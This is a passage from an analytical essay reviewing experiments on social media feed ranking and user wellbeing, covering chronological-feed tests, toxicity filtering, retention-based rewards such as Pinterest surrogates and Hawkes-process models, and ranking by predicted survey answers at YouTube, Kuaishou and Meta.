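The largest academic tests of switching off a ranking algorithm also took place around the 2020 election. Guess and colleagues, in a 2023 paper written with Meta, moved some Facebook and Instagram users to a mostly chronological feed for three months. Time spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram, according to Cunningham and colleagues. The share of views going to untrustworthy content rose by 70% on Facebook and 20% on Instagram, because the usual rankings also include terms that push such content down. The researchers detected no change in users' political attitudes or polarization, the study's main subject. A chronological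 feed is therefore not automatically healthier, but the test provides little evidence about wellbeing.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues asked about wellbeing in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (2026). In the summer of 2023 they randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters of participants had been using the algorithmic feed before the experiment and the rest had chosen the chronological one, so the researchers could study the effect of switching the algorithm on separately from the effect of switching it off.

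Switching people from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one raised their engagement by 0.14 SD. Switching people the other way lowered it by about 0.06 SD, which was not quite statistically significant. Neither change had a significant effect on wellbeing.

The political results suggest caution about tests that only switch an algorithm off. Switching it on made people's opinions on several issues more conservative, but switching it off didn't have the opposite effect, apparently because users kept following accounts the algorithm had led them to. If a feed affects wellbeing in a similar way, for instance by getting someone to follow fitness models whose posts make her feel inadequate, a few weeks on a chronological feed won't undo the effect. The test of switching the algorithm on is more informative about such effects, but it included only 1,206 people, all of whom had previously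 chosen not to use the algorithm.

Few designers would replace engagement ranking with a chronological feed. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five other alternatives. Three came from a competition in which research teams proposed algorithms and a panel of academics judged them. A browser extension intercepted posts from Facebook, X and Reddit before they reached the user's screen, then reordered or removed some and added others. The experiment had 9,386 participants and ran for six months around the 2024 presidential election. The control group's posts passed through the same system unchanged and with the same delay, so a slower page could not explain any difference between the groups.

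A standard questionnaire measured wellbeing using five statements about the past two weeks, such as "I have felt cheerful and in good spirits". A second index recorded whether people had felt a meaningful connection with others on the platforms, learned something useful there, come across something that affected them negatively, or seen content they considered bad for the world.

| Ranking | What it did | Wellbeing (SD) | Experience (SD) | Facebook (min/day) | X (min/day) | Reddit (min/day) |
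|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion | −0.006 | −0.025 | −0.30 | +0.15 | −0.19 |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Also lowered posts with insults, threats or moral outrage | +0.003 | −0.016 | −0.37 | +0.48 | −0.22 |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones that defied party stereotypes | +0.013 | −0.064 | −0.46 | +0.36 | −0.14 |
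| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both parties | −0.013 | −0.010 | +0.06 | −0.51 | +0.01 |
| Add News | Inserted news from credible outlets on topics the user followed | −0.016 | −0.068 | −0.38 | +0.19 | −0.04 |
| All five together | | −0.003 | −0.038 | −0.37 | +0.32 | −0.20 |

None of the effects on wellbeing was significant. Experience got slightly worse overall, mainly because of Challenging Stereotypes and Add News. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news and posts that contradict people's preconceptions may be unpleasant, and that these two algorithms may have displaced posts from accounts users followed. In *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, the team's account of the project, they add that they never really tested the algorithms on users before launch. A platform would normally do this and might fix some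 of the problems.

The experience index isn't purely a measure of what is good for the user, who may want to see some posts she considers bad for the world. But it responded to changes that the wellbeing questionnaire missed, probably because its questions are about things that happen in the feed. Answers to the wellbeing questionnaire, such as how cheerful someone has felt for two weeks, also depend on sleep, work and family, which add noise unrelated to ranking.

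Engagement and experience also moved in opposite directions with Challenging Stereotypes. People who had it spent about 0.36 more minutes a day on X, roughly 12% more, and liked and shared more there, but their reported experiences across the three platforms got worse. A team at X that looked only at time and engagement would have considered it a success.

The time figures in the bottom row need some caution. A simple average of the five individual estimates gives smaller changes of −0.29 minutes on Facebook, +0.13 on X and −0.12 on Reddit. The published figures for all five algorithms together are almost identical to those for the two Uprank Bridging algorithms combined, probably because the other three started later, which left the statistical model with few comparable days from the control group. The general finding still holds, since four of the five algorithms raised time on X. That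 also suggests X's existing ranking did not maximize the time people spent there.

These algorithms had little opportunity to affect participants' lives. The extension worked only on desktop computers, where it recorded an average of about 8.5 active minutes a day across the three platforms, but about half of participants said they spent more than 90 minutes a day on social media. Most of what they saw probably came through feeds on their phones, which the researchers could not change.

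### Hiding toxic posts

*Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller experiment that did find an effect on mental health, though in a direction few people would have predicted. For six weeks, a similar browser extension hid toxic posts and comments on the same three platforms. It hid anything that a classifier predicted more than 33% of people would call toxic. The next post moved up to fill the gap, so users had no sign that anything was missing.

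Among the 664 participants, hiding toxic posts increased symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations. The share of people with at least moderate symptoms rose by 12 percentage points. Symptoms were still higher six weeks after the main survey, with the filter still on. Hiding a similar fraction of posts at random didn't change symptoms in one control group, so having fewer posts to read was not the cause.

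Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues think the filter cut people off from each other. Loneliness rose by 0.34 SD. If the extension hides a friend's furious argument about a school closure, the user is spared the insults but doesn't find out that her friend is upset. The effect was larger for people whose feeds had more posts from ordinary peers. It was 0.17 SD among people who mainly used Facebook and 0.21 SD among those who mainly used X, but only 0.01 SD among those who mainly used Reddit, where people gather around topics more than friendships. Supporters of either party were affected much more than independents, and most of the partisan posts that the filter hid came from the user's own side. People also came to think slightly less well of their own morality relative to others', perhaps because they saw less bad behaviour.

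The comparison with random hiding and the persistence of the effect make it unlikely that the result is entirely due to chance. The size of the effect is more doubtful, because significant results from small experiments tend to be overestimates. The standard error here was 0.05 SD, so an estimate had to reach about 0.10 SD to be significant. If the true effect were 0.05 SD, an experiment like this would detect it only about one time in six, and the significant estimates would average about 0.12 SD.

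There is also some evidence against a large effect. Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic moved toxic posts down the feed on the same three platforms, for longer and with more people. Its estimated effect on wellbeing was almost zero, with a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to +0.06 SD. The comparison is imperfect because the two experiments used different questionnaires and users could still find the downranked posts. But if seeing fewer toxic posts harmed most people by 0.15 SD, some harm would probably have shown up in this experiment.

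Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest labelling toxic posts and letting users decide whether to look, or treating posts from friends more leniently than those from influencers and institutions. They don't argue that platforms should give up on moderation, which can reduce violence against people who may never see the posts. A user might also feel lonelier with the filter on and still prefer it on reflection, but the researchers didn't ask users about this.

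### What a null result leaves open

Neither the tests on X nor the Prosocial Ranking Challenge rules out an effect of ranking on wellbeing. For each, the table gives the range of effects compatible with the results and the smallest effect it had an 80% chance of detecting, both calculated from the published estimates. Positive numbers mean better wellbeing.

| Test | Estimate (SD) | 95% confidence interval (SD) | Smallest detectable effect (SD) |
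|---|---|---|---|
| X, switching the algorithm on | −0.03 | −0.10 to +0.04 | 0.10 |
| X, switching the algorithm off | −0.01 | −0.05 to +0.03 | 0.06 |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, all five together | 0.00 | −0.04 to +0.03 | 0.05 |
| Prosocial Ranking Challenge, one ranking | −0.02 to +0.01 | Estimate ± 0.05 | 0.08 |

We can be fairly confident that none of these changes had an average effect as large as a typical psychological intervention's. But switching on X's algorithm could have harmed people more than leaving Facebook helped them, and the test would quite likely not have detected that harm.

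#### Small groups

An average can also hide a serious effect on a few people. Suppose a feed harms 2% of its users by one SD, perhaps because they have an eating disorder and it keeps showing them diet videos, and has no effect on anyone else. The average effect is 0.02 SD, and a test on random users would need about 39,000 people in each group to detect it. If researchers knew in advance who was at risk and compared only those people, they would need 16 per group, whom they could find by screening about 800 users for each group.

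Looking for the vulnerable group after an experiment is less reliable than naming it in advance, because anyone who checks twenty subgroups should expect one to look significant by chance. In the 2020 experiment, leaving Facebook seemed to benefit mainly people over 35, and leaving Instagram mainly women aged 18 to 24. Allcott and colleagues had not planned these comparisons for emotional state, so the results are better treated as hypotheses to test than as findings.

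#### What people post

Tests with a browser extension, like a platform's own holdouts, miss any change in what authors write. Stray and colleagues expect a larger reduction in polarization if a platform adopted one of their algorithms for everyone, partly because less polarized people also share less polarizing posts. The same argument applies to wellbeing, though the effect might not be beneficial. Authors could also learn to fake compassion, as they have learned to write clickbait.

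#### Years of use

Most trials measure what happens when people quit for a few weeks after years of use. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that critics of social media usually worry about the effects of joining and then staying for years. A teenager who joins at 13 might start comparing herself with influencers within three weeks, but once she is used to it, three weeks away may not break the habit. Longer abstinence could bring larger benefits, or smaller ones if people feel better at first because of the novelty and then adapt.

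#### Effects that need everyone to switch

Felton's main concern is scale. When one teenager quits, her friends still arrange parties on the app, share its videos with her and talk about what happened there. If some of them are depressed because of what they see, their mood can affect hers. Schools and other institutions have also adapted to a world in which nearly everyone is online. In simplified form, we might write

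gain in wellbeing = a × (1 if she quits, otherwise 0) + b × (share of her peers who quit)

Suppose that quitting social media improves a person's wellbeing by a, and that their peers quitting improves it by b. An ordinary trial measures only a, because the peers of both groups behave in much the same way. If, to use invented numbers, a is 0.05 SD and b is 0.20 SD, the trial finds a gain of 0.05 SD, but the gain if everyone quit would be 0.25 SD. The value of b could also be negative, if people benefit from having friends who are online. But some students would pay for everyone to leave TikTok and yet would have to be paid to leave by themselves, which suggests that b is positive and large for some groups. Felton claims only that small effects in ordinary trials are weak evidence against the idea that social media explains the decline in teenagers' mental health, not that the idea is correct.

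To measure b, researchers have to assign whole groups of connected people, such as schools or campuses, to the same condition. This usually takes many more participants, because people on the same campus resemble each other and so provide less independent information. With m people from each campus, the number needed rises by a factor of

1 + (m − 1)ρ

where ρ is the share of the variation in wellbeing that lies between campuses. With 500 students from each campus and ρ = 0.01, the factor is about 6. Detecting an effect of 0.05 SD would then take about 37,600 students in each condition, from 75 campuses. An effect of 0.25 SD would take far fewer, so a trial of this kind would be most practical if the collective effects are as large as critics suspect. A platform could run one on a change to its ranking by switching whole regions or friendship networks at once, which outside researchers with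 a browser extension would find very difficult.

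## Using return visits as the reward

A wellbeing test needs thousands of people, and its result may come months after a team has to decide. Platforms already record whether people come back, and this might work as a substitute. A user can click on a misleading headline before she finds out that it's misleading, but she already knows how today's visit went when she decides whether to open the app tomorrow.

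In the two-self model, the impulsive self can prolong a session, but only the reflective self decides whether to begin one. Visits therefore carry information about a user's welfare that session lengths lack. The decision to return can also reflect things the platform doesn't measure, such as a bad night's sleep. If people learn from experience, they will stop returning to a feed that keeps disappointing them, so over a long enough period, a company could get more of their time only by making that time worthwhile.

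### What happened at YouTube and Facebook

In 2011 YouTube tuned its recommendations to maximize clicks. Someone looking for footage of a recent fight might click on a picture of a punch, find a man in his living room talking about the fight, and then try more videos. The system counted each attempt as a success. In March 2012 YouTube made watch time the main factor instead, and daily views immediately fell by about 20%. According to Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy* (2015), just as many people kept visiting the site, and they spent more time watching.

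YouTube told creators that year that more watching was a sign of happier viewers. There is less evidence that viewers also became more loyal. Cunningham and colleagues describe the result as a long-term rise in retention, but YouTube's own account, which they cite, gives no figure for it. Its author concedes that "not all watchtime is equal" and recalls staying up late watching random videos when he could have been learning a language. When Fortune (2019) reported on a new measure called "quality watch time", YouTube had not yet decided how it would work.

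Two longer tests give better evidence for waiting before judging a change. When YouTube demoted tabloid-style videos, watch time fell by 0.5% at first but was up by three months. Facebook users with fewer quality filters were more active at first but less active by two years. Cunningham and colleagues report that filters against clickbait and pages full of advertisements had the biggest impact.

Clickbait could raise activity at first and lower it later. Suppose it raises activity by 0.5% immediately, and growing distrust then takes away 0.1 percentage points a month. Activity is up 0.4% after one month, back to where it started after five, and down 1.9% after two years. These numbers are invented, apart from the 0.4% that Facebook observed, but with any similar numbers, the clickbait would pass a two-week launch test.

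Both companies measured how much people used the service, so the tests don't show whether the people who stayed were better off. Clickbait is also relatively easy to detect from return visits, because the user is disappointed within seconds and knows why. Someone who sleeps badly after watching a run of good videos may never blame the app, and so may keep coming back.

Retention also favours engagement ranking, which critics hoped it would correct. Cunningham's *Ranking by Engagement* reports that users with engagement-ranked feeds consistently have much higher long-run retention than users with chronological ones. In a 2018 experiment, Facebook users with a partly chronological feed spent 3% less time there after ten days, and their use was still falling when the experiment ended. Yet Twitter users barely preferred the tweets that its ranking selected. Retention data alone can't show whether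 people benefit from a ranked feed in ways that their ratings of single tweets miss, or return for reasons that have little to do with benefit.

### Turning a late reward into an early one

Even a company that trusts retention will find it hard to measure precisely. If half of its users are active on a given day, a relative rise of 0.1% moves that share from 50% to 50.05%. This is 0.001 standard deviations, so by the 16/d² rule, a test based on a single day's visits would need about 16 million people in each group. Averaging over many days reduces that number, but few companies could test every change this way. A return visit also isn't tied to any one post.

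Engineers therefore look for a surrogate, something that happens soon after a recommendation and predicts whether the user will return. Pinterest, where people collect images called Pins, has described two attempts. Jiang, Ordorica and colleagues (2025), in *Save, Revisit, Retain*, built a surrogate from what people do with the Pins they save:

1. Match each saved Pin with the user's later visits to her own collection.
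2. Count the Pin as a success if she scrolls past it there on the same day, or taps on it within a week.
3. Train the ranking model to predict the chance that she will save a given Pin and then go back to it.
4. Add this prediction to the ranking score, with 1.27 times the weight of saving alone.

Suppose a user has a 6% chance of saving a craft project and a 1% chance of saving it and going back to it. For a hotel, the chances are 5% and 2%. With a weight of 1 on saving and 1.27 on saving and going back, the craft project scores 0.060 + 0.0127 = 0.0727 and the hotel scores 0.050 + 0.0254 = 0.0754. The hotel ranks higher, although the user is less likely to save it.

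In a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group, the new score raised the number of active users by 0.1% and total time spent by 0.39%.

Most of the surrogate's successes were probably cases of users scrolling past a saved Pin, which Jiang and colleagues consider a noisier signal than tapping. Same-day scrolling past a saved Pin was equivalent to 25.8% of all saves, and taps within a week to 9%. The new score also favoured topics that people like to look at again. Saves rose most for topics such as beauty, architecture and entertainment, and tended to fall for finance, health and quotations. A user who saves a Pin of a back stretch and does it every morning from memory may get more from it than from a hotel Pin she looks at four times, but only the hotel Pin gets the extra reward.

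Pinterest's later paper, *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning*, describes a search through about a thousand candidate measures. The researchers took people who had been active on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks and recorded what they did on a single day. About 4% of them became active on at least three days in each of the next two weeks, and the researchers trained a model to identify this group from that single day's behaviour. Given one person who became active and one who didn't, the model ranked the first higher 65% to 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

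Clicking more than usual predicted that a user would return, but once the researchers adjusted for how many Pins she had seen, more clicks predicted that she was less likely to return. Someone who usually clicks on 4 Pins out of 50 and today clicks on 10 out of 200 has clicked more, but her rate has fallen from 8% to 5%. She may be searching without finding much. Saves and deeper exploration of related Pins predicted a return with or without the adjustment.

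Pinterest then rewarded recommendations that led to saves, downloads or screenshots later in the same session, and penalized Pins that people left within one second of opening them. Results for the home feed improved overall, but over a longer period, engagement and retention fell among users outside the core group. The team cut the threshold to half a second for those users, and in a month-long test the number of active users trended upwards in both groups.

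A surrogate can predict returns without causing them. Someone planning a new kitchen will save many Pins and come back often, but a bigger save button would only produce more saves, without giving people a new reason to return. The same problem affects Pinterest's case for encouraging longer sessions. People came back about 2.2 hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes than after shorter ones, but enthusiasts tend to both have longer sessions and return sooner. The researchers acknowledge that this evidence is observational. A company that uses long sessions as a stand-in for retention is also rewarding session length, the measure that retention was supposed to improve on.

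### Using the timing of visits

In *System-2 Recommenders* (2024), Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues propose using the timing of visits as well as their number. They assume that an impulsive pull back to the app fades quickly, while the effect of a worthwhile session lasts. They call the impulsive process System 1 and the deliberate one System 2, after the psychological theory of fast and slow thinking.

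Their formula gives the rate at which a user is likely to arrive at time t:

λ(t) = μ + Σ [α₁β₁e^(−β₁(t−s)) + α₂β₂e^(−β₂(t−s))]

The sum runs over all her past visits, and s is the time of each.

- **μ** is the rate at which she would visit anyway.
- **α₁** is the number of extra visits that a session triggers because it was moreish.
- **α₂** is the number that it triggers because it was useful to her.
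- **β₁** and **β₂** are the speeds at which the two effects fade, with β₁ larger than β₂.

Both α₁ and α₂ depend on what she saw in that session. Statisticians call this a Hawkes process and also use it to model earthquakes, where one shock makes others more likely for a while.

In their simulations, Agarwal and colleagues set μ = 0.3, β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1. Suppose time is measured in days, and a user with no other recent visits spends one session on either celebrity gossip (α₁ = 0.4, α₂ = 0.1) or cooking lessons (α₁ = 0.1, α₂ = 0.4). Her arrival rates are as follows.

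| Time since the session | Visits per day after gossip | Visits per day after cooking lessons |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 1.10 |
| 6 hours | 0.97 | 0.76 |
| 12 hours | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| 1 day | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| 2 days | 0.31 | 0.35 |

Over time, each session directly triggers an average of half an extra visit, so a platform that only counted visits would value the sessions equally. A platform that checked after 12 hours would prefer the gossip, because 77% of its extra visits have happened by then, compared with 49% for the cooking lessons. Only the way the extra visits decline over time shows which session was more useful to her.

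The method estimates μ, β₁, β₂ and each user's two sets of tastes by finding the values that make her actual visit times most likely. It then ranks items by how much they should add to α₂. Agarwal and colleagues prove that with enough data this recovers the true values, if the two effects fade at different speeds and some other conditions hold. One condition is that what she sees on a visit doesn't depend on when her earlier visits happened. A feed that updates after every session will usually violate this condition.

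The method was tested only on synthetic data generated from the model it assumes. Ranking by estimated usefulness achieved the highest usefulness possible in the simulation. Ranking by engagement achieved almost half of that when moreishness and usefulness were slightly opposed. The estimates of users' tastes were very poor when the effects of moreishness and usefulness faded at the same speed. The method can therefore find the pattern where it exists, but the test doesn't show whether real people's visits follow it.

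One of the experiments used about a million sessions from a single simulated user. A real person who opened an app ten times a day would need 280 years to produce as many. Agarwal and colleagues suggest pooling people who behave alike, which would work only if those people also find the same kinds of things useful.

More basically, how quickly people return may be a poor guide to value. Someone waiting for a friend's reply may come back within minutes for something she cares about, but the model would class this as impulse. It could also count a years-long habit of scrolling in bed as lasting usefulness. Agarwal and colleagues say they don't model long-term addiction, and warn that a platform trying to maximize daily active users might make every session tempting enough to bring people straight back.

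### Returning without being better off

Habit is the most serious objection to using retention as a reward. Livella, Bolis and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Problematic Social Media Use through Paired Recommender Systems with Contrasting Objectives*, simulated users who choose each action by its

combined value = w × planned value + (1−w) × habitual value

where the planned value comes from thinking ahead, the habitual value comes from past rewards, and w is the weight on thinking ahead. Suppose that opening the app has a planned value of −1 and a habitual value of +1, and that doing nothing is worth zero. With w = 0.3, the combined value is −0.3 + 0.7 = 0.4, and the user opens the app although she expects to be worse off. With w = 0.6, it is −0.2, and she leaves it closed.

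When the simulated recommender maximized engagement, users who found most content highly addictive mostly settled into overuse, while those who found most content non-addictive gradually left. Retention in that simulation would therefore be highest among the people the feed served worst. Self-control problems are estimated to cause nearly a third of real social media use, which suggests that the concern applies to real users too.

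Notifications also bring people back, and Jiang and colleagues list them among the reasons a return may have little to do with earlier recommendations. Pinterest later used its surrogate rewards to rank notifications too, and weekly active users rose by about 0.11%. Many of those users may have been glad of the reminder, but a system rewarded whenever someone returns will favour any message that brings people back, including one that only makes them anxious about missing something.

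A return visit shows only that the app was better than whatever else was available at that moment. A nurse who finishes work at three in the morning, when her friends are asleep, may open a mediocre feed every night. Conversely, someone who uses an app to plan a wedding or learn to knit may stop visiting because she got what she came for, which a retention metric would count as a failure.

Social pressure keeps people on a platform even if they would prefer that nobody used it, as with the students who would pay for everyone on campus to leave TikTok. If friends arrange everything in one app, each of them has to check it, and a change that increases what they lose by staying away will raise retention.

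Even without these pressures, retention may give little warning, because users may keep visiting until they suddenly quit, as they do in the model by Kleinberg and colleagues.

### Telling a habitual return from a valued one

A platform can't tell habit from value using visit logs alone, because both produce regular visits. It can learn more by changing something for a random group of users and seeing who still comes. Psychologists test for habit in a similar way, by making a reward less attractive and checking whether the behaviour continues. Suppose that 60% of users normally return the next day, and that a platform shows a random group a duller feed for a week. The figure falls to 40% among people who mostly look up recipes but only to 59% among people who mostly scroll in bed. The second group's visits hardly depend on how interesting the feed is.

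Several kinds of data would help, and each has a weakness.

| Data | Suggests a valued return | Suggests a habitual or prompted return | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|---|
| How the visit began | She searched for something in particular | She opened the app at the usual time, with no purpose | Reading the news every morning can be a valued routine |
| Notifications turned off at random | She visits as often as before | Her visits fall | She may have wanted the reminders |
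| A duller feed for a week, at random | Her visits fall | Her visits hardly change | She may expect the feed to improve |
| A month away from the app | She goes back to her earlier level of use | She uses it less and doesn't miss it | Her friends may draw her back |
| A question at randomly chosen visits: "Are you glad you opened the app?" | She usually says yes | She often says no | People who have left can't answer |

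The experiment with a duller feed makes the product worse for the people in it, so a company would have good reason to keep it small and short. The company could also improve the feed for a random group. That is kinder but less informative, because people who already visit every day can't return much more often.

A company could combine the last row with its visit counts and reward only the returns that people are glad of. Suppose a gossip session triggers 0.5 extra visits and users are glad of 30% of them, while a cooking session triggers 0.3 and users are glad of 80%. Gossip would earn the higher reward if every extra visit counted, but cooking would earn more if only valued visits did, by 0.24 to 0.15. The company would still need a long holdout to count the people who had left, since a question asked when the app opens can't reach them.

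## Predicting users' own judgments and ranking by them

Someone who says she is glad she opened the app has judged the whole visit, and her answer doesn't tell the feed which post to put first. For that, a company needs people's judgments of individual posts. Participants in the Twitter audit had rated every tweet in their simulated feeds, but a working feed chooses among thousands of posts that the user has never seen, so it has to predict what she would say. The usual procedure has five steps:

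1. Choose a question about a single item.
2. Ask it about a random sample of the items people see.
3. Train a model on the answers, so that it can predict what any user would say about any item.
4. Correct for the fact that some people answer more readily than others.
5. Add the prediction to the ranking score.

YouTube has ranked videos this way for years. *Recommending What Video to Watch Next* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2019) described a ranking system that predicted both engagement, such as clicks, and what it called satisfaction, such as likes and ratings. YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts the time they spent on it as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. The company trains a model on these ratings to predict everyone else's, and holds some back to check its predictions. By 2024, according to *Learned Ranking Function* (Wu, Zhao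 and colleagues, 2024), users' satisfaction with the videos they watch had become the main reward for the system that orders YouTube's recommendations.

### What to ask

Companies ask users different questions, and the choice of question largely determines which standard of welfare the feed will serve. Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video company, asks "Are you satisfied with this video?" while the video is still playing. Li, He and colleagues (2026) explain in *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* that they based this question on the theory of experienced utility.

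| Question | What the answer comes closest to |
|---|---|
| Are you satisfied with this video? | Experienced utility |
| Was this video worth your time? | Remembered utility, compared with other uses of the time |
| Do you want to see more or fewer posts like this? | Reflective preference, if the user stops to think |
| How well does this video match your interests? | What the user likes, whether or not it is good for her |
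| How likely are you to come back for more posts like this? | A forecast of retention |

Small changes in wording matter too. Participants in the workshop that Cunningham and colleagues describe had often found that asking whether a post makes the user angry gets very different answers from asking whether it would make other people angry. They also found it hard to get answers other than 4 or 5 on a five-point scale. "Worth your time" is an easy standard to meet, so a mildly amusing clip and the best lecture someone has seen all month may both get a 5, and a model trained on those answers can't learn to rank the lecture higher. YouTube once dealt with this by offering "not good" and four degrees of praise, up to "absolutely outstanding".

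A company can also word its questions to get the answers it wants. Former Facebook employees have said that the company asked users whether posts were "good for the world" because the answers matched its existing measures of misinformation. Such a question can help justify a policy the company already favoured, but it is a poor way to learn what users think.

*Retentive Relevance* (Bakhshi, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a user's answer to a question about one video helped predict whether they would watch more videos the next day. It compared three questions on one of Meta's video feeds, with 59,000 to 76,000 answers to each from 18 countries. A model using only a user's past behaviour and other background data was right 78% of the time. Adding the user's answer about whether the video was worth their time, or whether it matched their interests, made no significant difference.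 Adding their answer about how likely they were to come back raised the figure to 83%.

That makes the last question the most useful for a company that wants retention, but people also return out of habit. Someone may find a video on fixing a tap well worth her time and have no reason to return the next day, so "worth your time" could be a good measure of value even if it doesn't predict retention.

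Users' judgments also can't establish that a video is accurate. When Facebook used predicted "worth your time" answers to rank political content in 2020, views of misinformation fell by 12% in a 15-day test, so users' judgments often align with accuracy. But YouTube points out that someone may be very satisfied with a video claiming that the Earth is flat, and it demotes such videos whatever viewers say about them.

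### Who gets asked, and who answers

Kuaishou shows its question on about 0.5% of video views, and viewers respond less than 2% of the time, so it gets fewer than one answer for every 10,000 views. The question appears only after someone has watched for seven seconds or reached the halfway point. Viewers have therefore seen enough to judge, but the company rarely gets answers about videos that people skip at once. Bakhshi and colleagues asked about videos at random, including skipped ones.

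Sending surveys to a random sample of users doesn't help if the people who answer differ from those who don't. *Deconfounding User Satisfaction Estimation from Response Rate Bias* (Christakopoulou, Traverse and colleagues, 2020) found that, in data from a large recommender system at Google, only about 2% of people responded, and they responded more often when they were more satisfied.

Suppose a company shows 50,000 questions to heavy users and 50,000 to occasional users. Of the heavy users, 80% are satisfied and 3% answer, which gives 1,200 satisfied answers out of 1,500. Of the occasional users, 40% are satisfied and 1% answer, which gives 200 out of 500. The raw answers suggest that 70% of people are satisfied, when the true figure is 60%. To correct this, the company divides each answer by the probability of getting it:

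1,200/0.03 + 200/0.01 = 60,000 satisfied out of 100,000

Christakopoulou and colleagues trained one network to predict both how satisfied a user would be and how likely the user was to answer a survey. They used the second prediction to give more weight to answers from users who were unlikely to respond, a method called inverse propensity weighting. In a live test, signs of dissatisfaction fell among nearly all groups of users, most of all among those who rarely answer surveys, but rose slightly among the most frequent responders.

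The correction works only for differences the company can observe. If satisfied occasional users answer more often than dissatisfied ones who look the same in the data, the weighted figure will still be too high. Very large weights also make the estimates unstable, so Christakopoulou and colleagues capped them, which leaves some of the bias.

### What weak prediction buys

One platform told the workshop that its predictions typically had a correlation of about 0.2 with people's actual answers. This is weak, but it can still help because a feed shows only a small part of what it could show. If predictions follow a bell curve, the top tenth average 1.75 standard deviations above the mean. The actual answers for those items would then average 0.2 × 1.75 = 0.35 standard deviations above their own mean.

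| Correlation | Average answer, top tenth by prediction (SD) | Average answer, top hundredth (SD) | Chance that an item from the top tenth gets an above-average answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 50% |
| 0.1 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 57% |
| 0.2 | 0.35 | 0.53 | 64% |
| 0.5 | 0.88 | 1.33 | 84% |

At a correlation of 0.2, the model is wrong about many individual posts, but someone who sees fifty posts in a session would notice the difference in the average. A gain of 0.35 SD is much larger than the 0.06 SD gain from Twitter's ranking over simply showing the newest tweets, although the two numbers come from different questions and different pools of posts.

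A real feed will gain less than this. Some of the correlation may come from predicting which users give high ratings in general. If Ana gives everything a 5 and Ben gives everything a 3, a model can predict their answers perfectly without providing any basis for ordering Ana's feed. A team should therefore check how well its model predicts the differences between one person's answers. The ranking score also contains other terms, so the posts at the top won't be those with the highest predicted answers. The same model may also predict answers well for posts about cats and badly for posts about politics, as several platforms in the workshop had found.

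People may have information about their own tastes that recommender models lack. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *You Know What You Will Like*, used data from the film site MovieLens, which had asked members how they expected to rate films they hadn't seen. The members predicted their own ratings better than recommender systems did. But members left 98.8% of the requests unanswered, and few people would stop to predict whether they'd like a 20-second video.

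### Putting the prediction into the feed

Facebook asks a random sample of viewers of Reels, its short-video feed, how well a video matches their interests. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) describes a small model that learns from the answers how to combine the main system's existing predictions, such as the chance of a like, to predict interest. When the company's earlier rules of thumb identified a video as matching someone's interests, they were right 48.3% of the time. The new model is right 63.2% of the time.

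Given such errors, it makes sense to act only on confident predictions. Bakhshi and colleagues added a fixed bonus to a video's score if the predicted chance of a favourable answer was above 0.76. Below 0.38, they subtracted an amount proportional to the shortfall, so a video at 0.20 lost six times as much as one at 0.35. Videos in between kept their scores. They set the thresholds so that 80% of promotions but only 60% of demotions would be correct. The mistaken demotions were mostly small if those videos' predictions lay close to the lower threshold.

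Li and colleagues faced a different problem at Kuaishou, where the ranking model learns continuously from so much behavioural data that the few survey answers would have little effect. They gave the answers their own small set of parameters, which training on behaviour can't change. A further step then trains the main model to rank videos that satisfied people above those that didn't. The company adds no separate survey term to the score, because the main model has already learned from the answers.

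All three systems did well in live tests.

| Test | Users' judgments | Engagement | Retention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook Reels, interest question, over 10 million users | High ratings +5.4%, low ratings −6.8% | Total engagement +5.2% | Improved, no figure given |
| Meta, question about coming back, 14 days | "Not interested" −2.6%, reported content −1.4% | Like rate +0.17% | Sessions per user +0.03% |
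| Kuaishou, satisfaction question, 7 days, one of two settings | Satisfied +0.9%, dissatisfied −0.7% | Watch time +0.6% | 7-day retention measure +0.04% |

These results show that a company can rank partly by survey answers without immediately losing engagement. They are weaker evidence that users are better off. Companies are more likely to publish changes they launched, and less likely to launch changes that reduced engagement. Meta used its interest question, and Kuaishou its satisfaction question, both to train the ranking and to evaluate it, so the improvement shows that the training worked, but not that answers to a different question would also improve. The two tests with a stated length were too short to show the long-term effect on retention.

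Li and colleagues checked whether their question was valid by showing that satisfied viewers also engaged more with the video. Some agreement with engagement is reassuring, but if the answers matched it perfectly, the question would be useless because the company could just count engagement. The answers that matter most are about videos that people watched to the end but did not like.

### Predicting dislikes

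A company can also learn what to avoid showing from negative feedback buttons that are always on the screen, but people seldom press them. Cunningham and colleagues cite a 2022 Facebook analysis in which negative reactions were used about 0.5% as often as positive ones. A model can still learn from the few people who do react to predict what others would dislike.

Facebook trained a model to predict users' judgments of posts, partly on clicks on the "X" in the corner of each post. When it used the predictions in ranking, the "worth your time" measure rose by 3.3% and the measure of whether posts led to useful political discussions rose by 4.3%. Viral inflammatory content fell by 8% to 10%. Because the model was trained on the buttons and not on the survey questions, the improved survey answers are better evidence of improvement than a rise in its training signal would be.

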